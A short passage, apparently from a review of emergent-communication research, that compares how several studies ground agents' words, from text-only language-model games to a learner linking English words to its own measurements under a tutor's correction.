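The language models in Hua and colleagues' game never saw a dustpan. Its name and every message about it were text, so the game connected their words only to other words. The translating agents in Lee and colleagues' study did not see anything either. The pictures went to the network that calculated the reward, so they influenced the speaker's English without the speaker seeing them.

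Models that describe flags and the speakers in the cartoon game connect their messages to what they perceive. Capone's small networks connect their symbols both to the grids they see and to what the listener does with the symbols, but people would have trouble naming the categories. Nevens and colleagues' learner comes closest to the most demanding kind of grounding, a connection to categories that people share. It linked each English word to its own measurements, and the tutor corrected it whenever it pointed at something a person would not have meant.
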